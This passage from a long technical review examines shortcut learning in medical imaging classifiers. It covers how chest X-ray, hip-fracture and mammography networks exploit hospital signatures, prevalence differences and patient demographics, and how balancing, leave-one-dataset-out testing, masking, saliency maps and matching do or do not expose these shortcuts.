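The damage also varied with the disease. Adding a second hospital nearly always helped networks detect an enlarged heart and often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, although the prevalence of both differs a lot between hospitals. The researchers suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so networks gain less from a shortcut. For most diseases, adding a hospital did more harm the rarer the disease was there relative to the base hospital. A regression using the ratio of the two prevalences predicted changes that correlated at 0.57 with the actual ones. The trend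 is plausible but weaker than that correlation suggests, because the regression also had separate terms for each of the nine labels. If the researchers scored it on the same 108 settings they had fitted it to, pure noise would have given a correlation of about 0.4.

### Recognising hospitals from a few pixels

Zech and colleagues' map of hospital clues probably overstated how widely the clues were spread across the image. Compton and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the network only a square cut from the centre of each image. A dataset-identity classifier identified the correct hospital out of four 99.9% of the time from the whole image, 90% from a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and 73% from one of 8 by 8 pixels, roughly a thousandth of the image. Guessing would give 25%. From the 8 by 8 square, a network could distinguish Boston and Stanford images from NIH and Spanish ones 99.6% of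 the time. No corner marker appears in the middle of the chest, so cropping or covering the markers would not hide the hospital.

The researchers also examined networks trained only to detect disease. They took the numbers each network computes just before its final answer and fitted a simple linear classifier to predict the hospital from them. They did this separately for diseased and healthy patients so that disease status could not help identify the hospital. The classifier was almost always right, even about hospitals that had supplied none of the network's training images. Predictions of disease from the same numbers were only 70–80% accurate. Training at a single hospital doesn't reward a network for learning what other hospitals' images look like, so signs of the hospital seem to remain in almost any detailed description of an X-ray.

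### Balancing the prevalences

Because the signature is so hard to remove, the other option is to break its link with the label. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding negatives from the hospital with the lower prevalence until the two prevalences matched. Earlier, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that simple methods like this could compete with much more elaborate ones, and Zech and colleagues' balanced cohort showed almost no gap between internal and external scores.

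Adding the second hospital had hurt performance in 47 settings. The balanced mixture did better than the unbalanced one in 45 of these, and it also beat training on the base hospital alone in 33 of the 47. In the other 14, it was best not to add the second hospital. Balancing reduced performance in 26 of the 61 settings where adding the second hospital had already helped.

Much of this second kind of failure probably comes from discarding images. Raising NIH's pneumonia prevalence to Boston's would require discarding about 91,000 of its 113,000 X-rays. When the researchers kept the training set the same size, the share of settings in which balancing hurt fell from about a quarter to 16%.

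Some failures would remain with unlimited data. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, reproduced them with pictures of handwritten digits. Their network classified digits as low or high, and a strip of red or blue noise at the top of the image represented the hospital. When colour was correlated with digit class in training, worst-group accuracy was 38% on test images without that correlation. Balancing the training data raised it to 84%. The researchers then added a green cross whose position was also correlated with digit class, and balanced only the colour. Worst-group accuracy was 56%, because the network could still use the cross. In a hospital, the cross might be a scanner or a ward. Equalising prevalence between two hospitals does not remove differences in prevalence between wards within one of them.

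In their last experiment, the colour depended on the digit as well as on the pretend hospital, and worst-group accuracy after balancing was zero. Something similar could happen if hospital A X-rayed everyone at the bedside and hospital B only its sickest patients. Even with prevalence equal at both, a network could still learn that an X-ray from a fixed machine means a healthier patient. That holds at B but would fail at a hospital that sends its sick patients to the fixed machine. Compton and colleagues explain their own failures in a related way, citing a theoretical result that balancing can fail when the image does not fully reveal the hospital. One of their nine labels weakly supports this explanation. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), and the hospital was also hardest to predict from the internal numbers of networks trained on that label, at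 93% against 99%.

Text has the same problem. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) finds that balancing the data stops a language model from relying on features that do not themselves affect the label, such as a film's title in a review. It does not work for features that partly determine the label, such as how many words two sentences share when the task is to decide whether one follows from the other. Attempts to correct detectors of malicious prompts, discussed below, have also failed.

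### The training sets that remain

In each round of LODO, a network can still gain by recognising the sources left in training if their prevalences differ. We can calculate how much it gains from the sizes and prevalences of the four X-ray collections. With more than two sites, the site-only classifier scores each image by its hospital's prevalence, and the classifier's AUC on the training data is as follows.

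| Left out | Pneumonia | Fluid in the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Boston | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Stanford | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| NIH | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Spain | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The reward for recognising the hospital remains in all eight rounds, and in two of them it is larger than with all four collections. LODO therefore does not prevent a model from learning a source shortcut, and the model it tests may well have learned one.

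Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation also does not reliably expose the shortcut. Images from the left-out hospital have their own signature, and the network may treat them like images from whichever training hospital they resemble. If this shifts all their scores by the same amount, the AUC at the left-out hospital does not change, but a fixed cut-off produces too many false alarms or too many missed cases. The AUC falls if the network learned less about the disease because it relied on the shortcut, or if images from the left-out hospital resemble different training hospitals with no consistent pattern. A good LODO AUC therefore shows that the model ranks patients well at the left-out hospital, but not that its scores are independent of where an image came from.

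### When more hospitals help

Adding more hospitals does not necessarily make the shortcut less predictive. If a hundred hospitals of equal size were split evenly between the prevalence of A and that of B, site identity alone would still give an AUC of 0.70, as it does with two. The shortcut would be harder to learn, however. Any visible difference is enough to separate two hospitals, but among a hundred, a dark background or a certain typeface will turn up at hospitals of both kinds and predict little, so the network may have to learn the hospitals one by one. More hospitals should therefore help when their signatures are unrelated to their prevalences. They will not help if the hospitals with more disease have something visible in common, such as portable machines, and they would make the problem worse if each new source contributed only positives.

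The best evidence that more sources help comes from patient records. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) used four intensive-care datasets from the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis, leaving out each dataset in turn. When a network trained on one dataset was tested on another, its AUC could fall by as much as 0.21. Networks trained on three datasets usually did about as well on the fourth as the best single-source network. This is useful because nobody knows in advance which single source will be best, but it does not show that the networks learned something more general. The pooled networks also often overestimated patients' risk, as one would expect if they had carried over the wrong prevalence. The researchers tried five training methods designed to favour patterns that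 hold at several hospitals, and none consistently beat ordinary training.

One of the four datasets covers 208 American hospitals, and earlier studies that divided it by region found hardly any loss in performance between regions. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that with so many hospitals in the training data, nearly every new hospital resembles at least one of them. But pooling data also adds patients, and *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) still lists as an open question whether a greater variety of hospitals helps independently of sample size.

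Similarity between hospitals does seem to matter. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 hospitals from that large American dataset, using 1,500 patients from each. In the examples they give, adding one hospital's data to another's training data changed the AUC by between −0.01 and +0.08. To choose hospitals in advance, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart and used its confidence as a measure of distance. For one hospital, adding the three nearest raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding the three most distant lowered it to 0.826. Adding the three nearest also cut accuracy in the worst-off group of patients from 0.75 to 0.50, possibly by chance, since the groups were small. The distance predicted losses between hospitals only weakly (correlation −0.30), though differences in age, sex and race did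 no better.

Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested the extreme case, in which the added sources supply only positives. Their base was a Canadian breast-screening programme in which 1.29% of 5,997 examinations were suspicious. The AUC on new Canadian images was 0.737. It fell to 0.644 when they added abnormal cases from a Chinese collection, to 0.640 with cases from an American one and to 0.620 with both. A classifier could identify an image's collection almost perfectly, and the researchers attribute the drop to a source shortcut. But a network that had learned to call outside images abnormal should have scored very well on their test that mixed outside positives with Canadian negatives, and the AUC there was only about 0.65. The added cases were mostly obvious cancers, some scanned from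 old film, so they may instead have been poor preparation for the subtle findings of a screening programme.

Sometimes a model will do poorly at a hospital no matter how many other hospitals' data it is trained on. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. Models trained on data from many institutions did very well on a separate multi-institution test but much worse at one particular hospital. Models built by the same method on that hospital's own records did very well there. Whether a child goes to intensive care depends partly on how many beds and nurses the hospital has, so similar children can get different labels at different hospitals.

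## COVID-19 on chest X-rays: all positives from one source, and external tests that miss the shortcut

Balancing prevalences requires every hospital to supply X-rays of patients both with and without the disease, and early COVID-19 research lacked such data. Few researchers had access to hospital images in the spring of 2020, so most downloaded X-rays of COVID-19 patients from newly assembled public collections and took most of their negatives from older ones.

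### How researchers assembled the image sets

The main source of positives was a GitHub repository of X-rays collected from figures in scientific papers and elsewhere online. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, counted 144 frontal images in it that April. They describe a study that combined 50 COVID-19 images from this repository with 50 of healthy children from a data-science website and reported 98% accuracy. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, report that the children in such studies were one to five years old, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A network could therefore have classified nearly every image correctly by distinguishing children from adults.

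Larger datasets had similar problems. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (Harkness, Hall and colleagues, 2021) examined COVIDx, the most widely used one, which sorted images from five repositories into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. The COVID-19 images from one repository consistently showed a disc-shaped marker, and almost all the images of children were in the non-COVID classes. The labels were also poor, since only 264 of the 4,305 "pneumonia" images from one source had originally carried that label.

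Harkness and colleagues trained three published network designs on COVIDx. Accuracy was 86–88% on new COVIDx images and 22–45% on X-rays from hospitals in Leeds, where labelling every X-ray COVID-19 would have been 45% accurate. Accuracy probably fell partly because the task was harder. COVIDx excluded X-rays that were abnormal but showed no pneumonia-like patches, and a hospital cannot exclude such patients.

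### Why correction fails under complete confounding

Source and label are almost completely confounded in sets like these, but the usual corrections need at least some overlap between the sources. If a collection has no positives, discarding negatives cannot raise its prevalence above zero, and there are no positives to weight more heavily in training. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, also rule out unsupervised domain adaptation, methods that train a network to ignore differences between sources. When source and label coincide, making the sources indistinguishable to the network also prevents it from distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones.

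In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend addressing the shortcut by having each institution in a study supply both positives and negatives.

### Half the performance lost at new hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues released their audit as a preprint in 2020 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They followed the methods of published COVID-19 studies to train networks on two image sets. The mixed set combined negatives from NIH with images from the GitHub repository. The Valencia set was meant to be fairer because its positives and negatives came from the same Spanish region and were released by the same research team.

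| | Mixed set: NIH | Mixed set: GitHub | Valencia set: PadChest | Valencia set: BIMCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 408 | 96,270 | 1,596 |
| With COVID-19 | 0 | 312 | 0 | 1,596 |
| Average age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| Front-to-back views | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |

Networks trained on the mixed set had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from that set and 0.76 on the Valencia set. The University of Washington's Allen School, where the researchers worked, described this as accuracy falling by half, but only the AUC's margin above chance (0.5) roughly halved, from 0.492 to 0.26.

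Networks trained on the Valencia set did no better, scoring 0.995 internally and 0.70 on the mixed set, a loss of about 60% of their margin above chance. PadChest and BIMCV came from the same region, but PadChest came from one hospital and BIMCV from several, and the two covered different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks, which should be less able to learn incidental details, did not narrow it. The GitHub images might also have shown clearer disease, because many came from journal articles, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs looked normal. When the researchers counted Valencia patients as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of COVID-19, networks trained on the Valencia data scored 0.973 internally and 0.74 externally. The gap shrank from about 0.30 to 0.23,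 so the labels may explain a little of it, though a change that small could be due to chance.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues independently reached a similar result after cropping every image to a box around the lungs. Their network, trained on COVID-19 images from Germany and pneumonia images from NIH, had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. A score that far below chance suggests some of the new negatives resembled the German images more than the new positives did. When the training images for both classes came from Valencia, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63.

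The best evidence that data collection caused these failures comes from *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares a network trained on a later version of COVIDx with one trained on a similar number of X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital system. The Henry Ford positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and the same eight months.

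| Trained on | Internal AUC | Wisconsin | Valencia | Multi-hospital US collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Ben Ahmed and colleagues point out that radiologists cannot reliably diagnose COVID-19 from an X-ray alone, so the perfect internal score should have raised suspicion.

These networks probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that they were rarely or never used clinically, although at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research.

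### Saliency maps and edited X-rays

DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps to find out what their networks were using. These maps colour each part of an image by its influence on the network's score. The method gradually changes a reference image into the patient's X-ray and adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel along the way. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the markers for left and right, arrows drawn on the image, the bottom corners, or the diaphragm.

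A map of this kind suggests a shortcut, and editing the image can test it. The researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to 50%. The probability for the positive image fell only to about 99%, so that prediction also depended on other features. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. In another pair, where the maps had not highlighted the markers, swapping them had no significant effect, which is some evidence that the maps identified the features the network used.

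Patients' shoulders tended to be higher in the frame in the COVID-19 images. Copying a COVID-negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by several hundred, though the predicted probability remained below 1%. These edits involved only a few images, so they show that the networks could use such clues but not how often they did.

The researchers also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to look like positives, and vice versa. On the redrawn images, the COVID-19 networks' AUC fell from above 0.99 to below 0.15. The redrawing changed markers and image borders, but it also made the lungs paler or darker, as real disease would. This shows that the X-rays contained signs of disease that the networks could learn, but not how much the networks relied on them.

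Saliency maps are better for raising suspicion of a shortcut than for ruling one out. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), a study of skin-lesion classifiers, argues that a map centred on an irrelevant region is a reason to ignore the prediction, but a map centred on the lesion does not prove that the network has learned anything medically meaningful. Contrast and sharpness affect the whole image, so a network that relies on them may still produce a map that highlights the lungs. A map may also reflect the image more than the network. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random values.

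Reading maps also takes many images and some judgement. Janizek warned that a network may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays. Harkness and colleagues had clinicians review 500 maps, which often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the hazy patches typical of COVID-19. Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained their network on 80 more COVID-19 images from Valencia and 80 more pneumonia images from Stanford. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on images from Valencia and from 12% to 94% on images from Stanford. Each source again supplied only one class, so the network may only have learned to recognise two more sources, and the maps did not show clearly whether it had.

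### Shortcuts that also work at the new hospital

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Suppose a network learns at hospital A that bedside X-rays usually belong to COVID-19 patients, because many of them are too ill to stand. Hospital B also uses portable machines for its sickest patients. If 60% of B's COVID-19 patients and 20% of its other patients have bedside X-rays, a network that recognises only the type of machine has an AUC at B of

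(1 + 0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.70.

This is the site-only formula with "bedside" in place of "hospital A". The network passes the external test with a respectable score even though it was never trained on an image from B and cannot recognize disease in the lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues apply this argument to their own results. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back, as it usually does at the bedside, or from back to front. These networks had AUCs of about 0.95 or more even on the image set not used for training, so a COVID-19 network could use the same clues at a new hospital. Half the performance had already disappeared because other clues did not transfer. The researchers therefore conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the original performance.

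The general argument is sound, but that conclusion goes further than the evidence. A clue can raise an external score only if the network recognises it at the new hospital and its link to COVID-19 has the same direction there. In both image sets, the collection with the positives had about 8 percentage points fewer women. Ranking men above women gives an AUC of only about 0.54 in each set, so sex can explain little of the external AUC of 0.76. Beam direction alone could give an AUC of 0.77 in the Valencia set, where front-to-back views were more common among the positives. But these views were less common in the GitHub repository than at NIH, so a network that had learned this clue from the mixed set would have scored lower in Valencia.

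The age difference also reversed between the two sets. Shoulder position differed in the same direction in both, so it may have raised the external score, but DeGrave and colleagues did not measure its contribution.

The AUC of 0.70 correctly describes how well the network ranks hospital B's patients, and it will hold while B uses its machines in the same way. But it does not show that the network would be useful to a doctor, who already knows which patients were too ill to leave their beds, or how well the network would do if B began X-raying everyone at the bedside to limit infection. Scoring bedside and fixed-machine X-rays separately would reveal the problem, because the network's AUC would be 0.5 in each group. To do this, someone has to suspect that the network relies on the type of machine, and the type has to have been recorded for each image.

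The Henry Ford network's steady external scores rule out heavy reliance on anything peculiar to Henry Ford. But COVID-19 patients at all four places may have been sicker than other patients and more often X-rayed in bed, and the network could have relied on those differences without its external scores falling.

### Hiding the part of the image that matters

If a network can still detect a disease after researchers cover the affected organ, it must be using something else in the image. Researchers can run this test without data from a second hospital. Early in the pandemic, Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs. A network could still distinguish images in the GitHub repository from those in each of three older collections, with an AUC of at least 0.92.

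They then tried a partial form of LODO on the blacked-out images. They trained networks to separate COVID-19 from everything else, leaving out one of the three negative collections each time, and tested them on that collection and on unused GitHub images. With the lungs missing, a fair test should give an AUC near 0.5, but the three scores were 0.68, 0.62 and 0.36. The GitHub repository supplied positives for both training and testing, so recognising that source could still raise the scores. The lowest score came from leaving out the children's X-rays. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that these looked so unlike the other negatives that the network classified them as COVID-19. Even with a dataset left out, two networks scored above chance and one below it for reasons unrelated to disease.

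In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller version on 93,203 PadChest X-rays and five conditions. They trained separate networks on whole images, images with the lungs covered, and images showing only the lungs. Even when a rectangle hid the lungs and their outline, networks trained and tested on such images had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model using only birth year, sex and view direction reached 0.60, so those facts alone do not explain the result. A radiology resident found only 2 of 35 cases in images with the lungs covered, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

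For all five conditions, networks trained on whole images performed better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible. This may reflect shortcuts, but covering the lungs can leave real evidence visible, and showing only the lungs can remove it. Fluid around the lungs, for example, can lie partly outside a tight outline. Lungs on a black background also look unlike anything in the training data. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that tight masks consistently reduced performance and looser masks reduced it less, and attributed this to the loss of useful context. High accuracy without the lungs is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than low accuracy with only the lungs.

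The test can also miss a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues repeated it on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye to detect glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc. The results appeared to show no shortcut, with an AUC of 0.68 on whole images, 0.78 on the disc alone, and 0.58 or 0.44 with the disc covered, depending on the shape of the mask.

The researchers then changed the size of the mask for one group of patients, either those with glaucoma or those without. A slight enlargement raised the disc-only network's AUC to 1.0, which suggests that it was using disc size. Doctors checking for glaucoma look at how much of the disc its central hollow takes up, and disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. Enlarging the mask also exposes tissue around the disc, so the experiment does not isolate disc size perfectly, but it casts doubt on a network that had passed the masking test.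 A saliency map would not have settled the question, because it could highlight the disc whether the network used its size or its hollow.

Covering the lungs also cannot reveal a shortcut inside them, such as contrast. Zhang and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by splitting 46,894 normal X-rays at random and altering the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network trained to separate the halves could learn only that alteration, since none of the patients had a visible disease. They then used these networks to rank images from COVID-19 datasets. On COVIDx, the contrast network separated positives from negatives with an AUC of 0.81 and the sharpness network with 0.84. On the three collections that had served as external tests, where positives and negatives came from the same institutions, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Each network detects only the difference it was trained on, so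 an AUC near 0.5 does not rule out a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

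## Hip fractures and patient demographics: telling the causes of a gap apart

Blacking out the lungs can show that a network relies on something other than disease, but it rarely identifies what. Hospital records can help identify it if they list the scanner, the department and the patient's symptoms for each image. Researchers can then change which patients they compare instead of altering the images.

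Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, did this with 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, one of the hospital systems in the pneumonia study. About 3% showed a fracture. For each X-ray, they had five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital had handled the X-ray, such as the scanner model, the department, the technician and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

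Classifiers given only the image predicted all 19 facts better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for a priority order, about the same as for fracture (0.78). Fifteen of the 19 facts were associated with fracture. A model given only the hospital-process facts available at the time of the X-ray, without the image, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

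### Matching the test set

The researchers used matching to find out how much of the image classifier's 0.78 score came from such facts. Matching means choosing a comparison group that resembles the patients in everything recorded except the disease.

Suppose a hospital used its emergency scanner for 70 of 100 patients with fractures and 200 of 1,000 without. A network that recognises only the scanner would have an AUC of (1 + 0.7 − 0.2)/2 = 0.75. If each fracture patient is compared with one fracture-free patient from the same scanner, 70 of those 100 comparison patients also come from the emergency scanner, and the network's AUC falls to (1 + 0.7 − 0.7)/2 = 0.5. A network that detects the fracture itself would keep its AUC. Calculating AUC within each site also removes the benefit of recognising a single variable, the site. Matching can account for many variables at once, even when no two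 patients agree on all of them, because it pairs each fracture patient with the most similar patient available.

Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 test X-rays with fractures and varied only the ones without.

| X-rays without fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| All 5,763 in the test set | 0.78 |
| Chosen at random, about one per fracture | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient facts | 0.67 |
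| Matched on patient and hospital-process facts | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) |

Choosing test cases at random made almost no difference to the network's performance, so the smaller test set and the higher share of fractures did not cause the later drops. Matching cases on age and sex also changed very little, and if the tests had stopped there, the network would have appeared not to rely on a shortcut. When the cases were also matched on hospital process, the network did no better than guessing.

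Some of the 0.09 drop attributed to patient facts may be due to the scanner. Matching on pain and falls also made fractures equally common on the two main scanners, probably because staff send patients with different symptoms to different departments. Matching on the hospital process first could therefore have given a different split from 0.09 for patient facts and 0.15 for the hospital process.

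Matching can also make the test harder. The matched patients without fractures were older and had fallen more often, so more of them may have had worn or damaged hips that look like fractures. That could lower a competent network's AUC by a few points, but it should not reduce it to chance, because a broken hip still looks different from an unbroken one. The researchers repeated the test on an earlier hip-fracture network from Adelaide, for which fewer variables were available. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched patients.

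The Mount Sinai network was poorly equipped to find fractures. The researchers shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels, ran them through a network trained on everyday photographs, and kept only ten summary numbers per image. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers, and a thin fracture line would hardly have affected them. The experiment therefore shows how high a network can score on confounders alone, but not how much a better network would rely on them.

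The Adelaide network had twice as many training images, a higher share of fractures, better labels and only emergency patients. It also used an enlarged image of the hip joint. Any of these differences could explain why it passed, but we can't tell from the comparison which one was responsible because they were all present together.

A network that relies on patient facts can also mislead a doctor who already knows them, because she may treat its score as independent evidence and count the patient's age and fall twice. In a simulation, Badgeley and colleagues combined the image score with the patient facts as though they were independent and got an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a single model trained on both. Adding the image score to all the recorded facts raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.90, so the image must have contained something the records lacked, whether a faint trace of the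 fracture or an unrecorded fact about the patient.

### Age and sex as shortcuts

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) changed the training data and kept the test fixed, whereas Badgeley and colleagues had changed the test and kept the network fixed. The task was to recognise heart failure in 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one large hospital. Networks could identify a patient's sex from the X-ray with an AUC of 0.96 and obesity with 0.91. For age, the AUC was 0.72 in these patients but 0.90 and 0.95 in the much larger Boston and Stanford collections.

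The researchers trained one network on skewed data, in which sex and heart failure coincided completely, and another on a similar amount of data in which they were unrelated. They tested both on the same 111 patients, among whom sex and heart failure were also unrelated. The AUC was 0.81 without the skew and 0.66 with it. When they repeated the experiment with pneumonia, the skew reduced the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53 in the Boston data and from 0.82 to 0.63 in the Stanford data. Because both networks were tested on the same data each time, differences in test patients, scanners or labels cannot explain these losses. Skews by age, obesity, race, insurance and marital status also reduced performance. A skew by pacemaker did not, but few patients had one.

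Jabbour and colleagues prevented much of the damage by first training a network on pneumonia, using data without the skew, and then adjusting only its last layer to recognise heart failure. With heart-failure data skewed by age, this raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.84. The method requires unskewed data for a related disease. The researchers also note that some skews, such as older people's greater risk of pneumonia, hold across hospitals and so remain useful at a new one.

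### Corrections that did not transfer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether a correction for demographic shortcuts that works at one hospital also works elsewhere. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston collection, using ordinary training and five alternatives. Some of the alternatives remove demographic information from a network's internal numbers or give more weight to neglected groups. They then tested the networks on five other collections, two from NIH and one each from Stanford, Spain and Vietnam.

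The main measure was the fairness gap, the difference between two groups of patients in how often a network misses disease. In Boston, ordinary networks' miss rates for enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and patients under 40. Some of the corrective methods closed this gap with little loss of AUC.

The networks with the best overall AUC in Boston also tended to have the best AUC elsewhere, but fairness often did not carry over. The researchers measured the correlation between fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere for 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic characteristic. It was negative for five combinations and weak for three more. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be fairer elsewhere too. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so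 choosing the fairest network in Boston would tend to mean choosing a less fair one for use elsewhere.

One network learned to recognise normal X-rays at Stanford, where it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate. In Boston, its error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points between them. These figures don't identify the cause of the gap. Only 10% of Stanford's X-rays were normal, against 40% of Boston's, and the researchers found significant differences between the collections in both the prevalences and the images.

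Later work has found similar gaps in newer systems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) used five chest X-ray collections to test a network that learns from images and text together. The network missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its disparities were larger than radiologists'. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, a lead researcher on the 2024 study, advises hospitals to evaluate any outside model on their own data.

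The cause of such gaps is more disputed. Yang and colleagues found that networks whose internal numbers contained more information about a patient's demographics also had larger fairness gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the examples they report. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether predictions depend on that information. In six pretrained networks, they removed the part of the internal numbers that a linear formula could use to predict a characteristic, then retrained a simple disease classifier on what remained.

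Sex could be read with an AUC of 0.94, yet removing it lowered the average AUC for disease by less than 0.001. Removing race lowered that average by 0.0015 and narrowed the AUC gap between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing signs of heart failure, which were harder to read, lowered the average by 0.018. How strongly a characteristic was associated with the disease explained about half of the variation in these reductions.

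This is compatible with Jabbour and colleagues' large effects, because they had made the association complete, whereas sex was only weakly linked to most findings in Kim and colleagues' Boston data. It also means that a gap between groups is poor evidence of a shortcut. However, the removal was incomplete, because a small neural network could still identify sex from the altered numbers with an AUC of 0.97. A more flexible disease classifier might have used that information too.

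Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, object to removing group information as a goal. If a network's internal numbers have the same distribution in two groups, it must flag the same share of patients in each. If 40% of one group and 10% of the other are ill, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 30 percentage points. In one of their non-medical datasets, removing group information reduced the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the difference in error rates between groups from 0.05 to 0.31.

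Parikh and colleagues' X-ray results are less damaging to the idea. For fluid in the lungs, partly removing information about sex narrowed the difference in error rates from 0.10 to 0.05 and lowered AUC by only 0.01, but it widened the gap between men and women in how reliable a positive result was. They suspect that removal helped in earlier studies because it was incomplete, and they accept that a network can hold more demographic information than it needs. The sensible aim is probably to reduce that excess. Yang and colleagues found that networks with less demographic information were fairer on data from elsewhere, which supports this aim.

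### One gap and three possible causes

If a new hospital has recorded each patient's sex, it is easy to measure how much a network's performance drops there for men and for women, but much harder to measure how much each cause contributes to the drop. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* trained networks on Stanford X-rays and tested them on NIH ones, which differed in the patients, the image acquisition and the labelling procedure. Differences in patients' ages alone can be large. In Yang and colleagues' data, 23% of the Spanish images but only 1% of the NIH images came from patients over 80, and 22% of the Vietnamese images came from children. Yet Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, presented large drops in performance between four X-ray collections as a problem of equipment and its settings.

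Suppose a network has an AUC of 0.85 at its home hospital and 0.73 at one left out of training, a drop of 0.12. The new hospital differs in source (the scanner and its image processing), population (the patients) and protocol (the rule for labelling an X-ray positive). Setting each of these to its home or new value gives eight combinations. The evaluation measures only the first and last rows of this table, where all three have their home values or all three have their new ones. The other scores are predictions from two hypothetical explanations of the drop.

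| Scanner | Patients | Labelling rule | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | Home | 0.85 (measured) | 0.85 (measured) |
| New | Home | Home | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Home | New | Home | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Home | Home | New | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New | New | Home | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| New | Home | New | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Home | New | New | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| New | New | New | 0.73 (measured) | 0.73 (measured) |

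Under explanation A, the scanner accounts for 10 points of the loss, and the patients and the labelling rule account for one each. Under explanation B, the patients account for seven points, the labelling rule for four and the scanner for one. Both explanations fit the two measured scores exactly. Testing more patients at the new hospital would make the 0.73 more precise but would not help decide between them. The difference matters because training on images from more scanners could recover most of the loss under A but almost none of it under B.

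### Test sets that would decide

Three additional test sets would each fill in one of the missing rows.

- The same patients on another scanner. If home patients also have an X-ray on the new hospital's type of scanner, with the labels unchanged, A predicts 0.75 and B predicts 0.84. Taking a second X-ray only for a test would expose patients to extra radiation, so researchers would need people whom doctors had already X-rayed on both machines within a short time. Pathologists can simply put the same tissue slide through two scanners.
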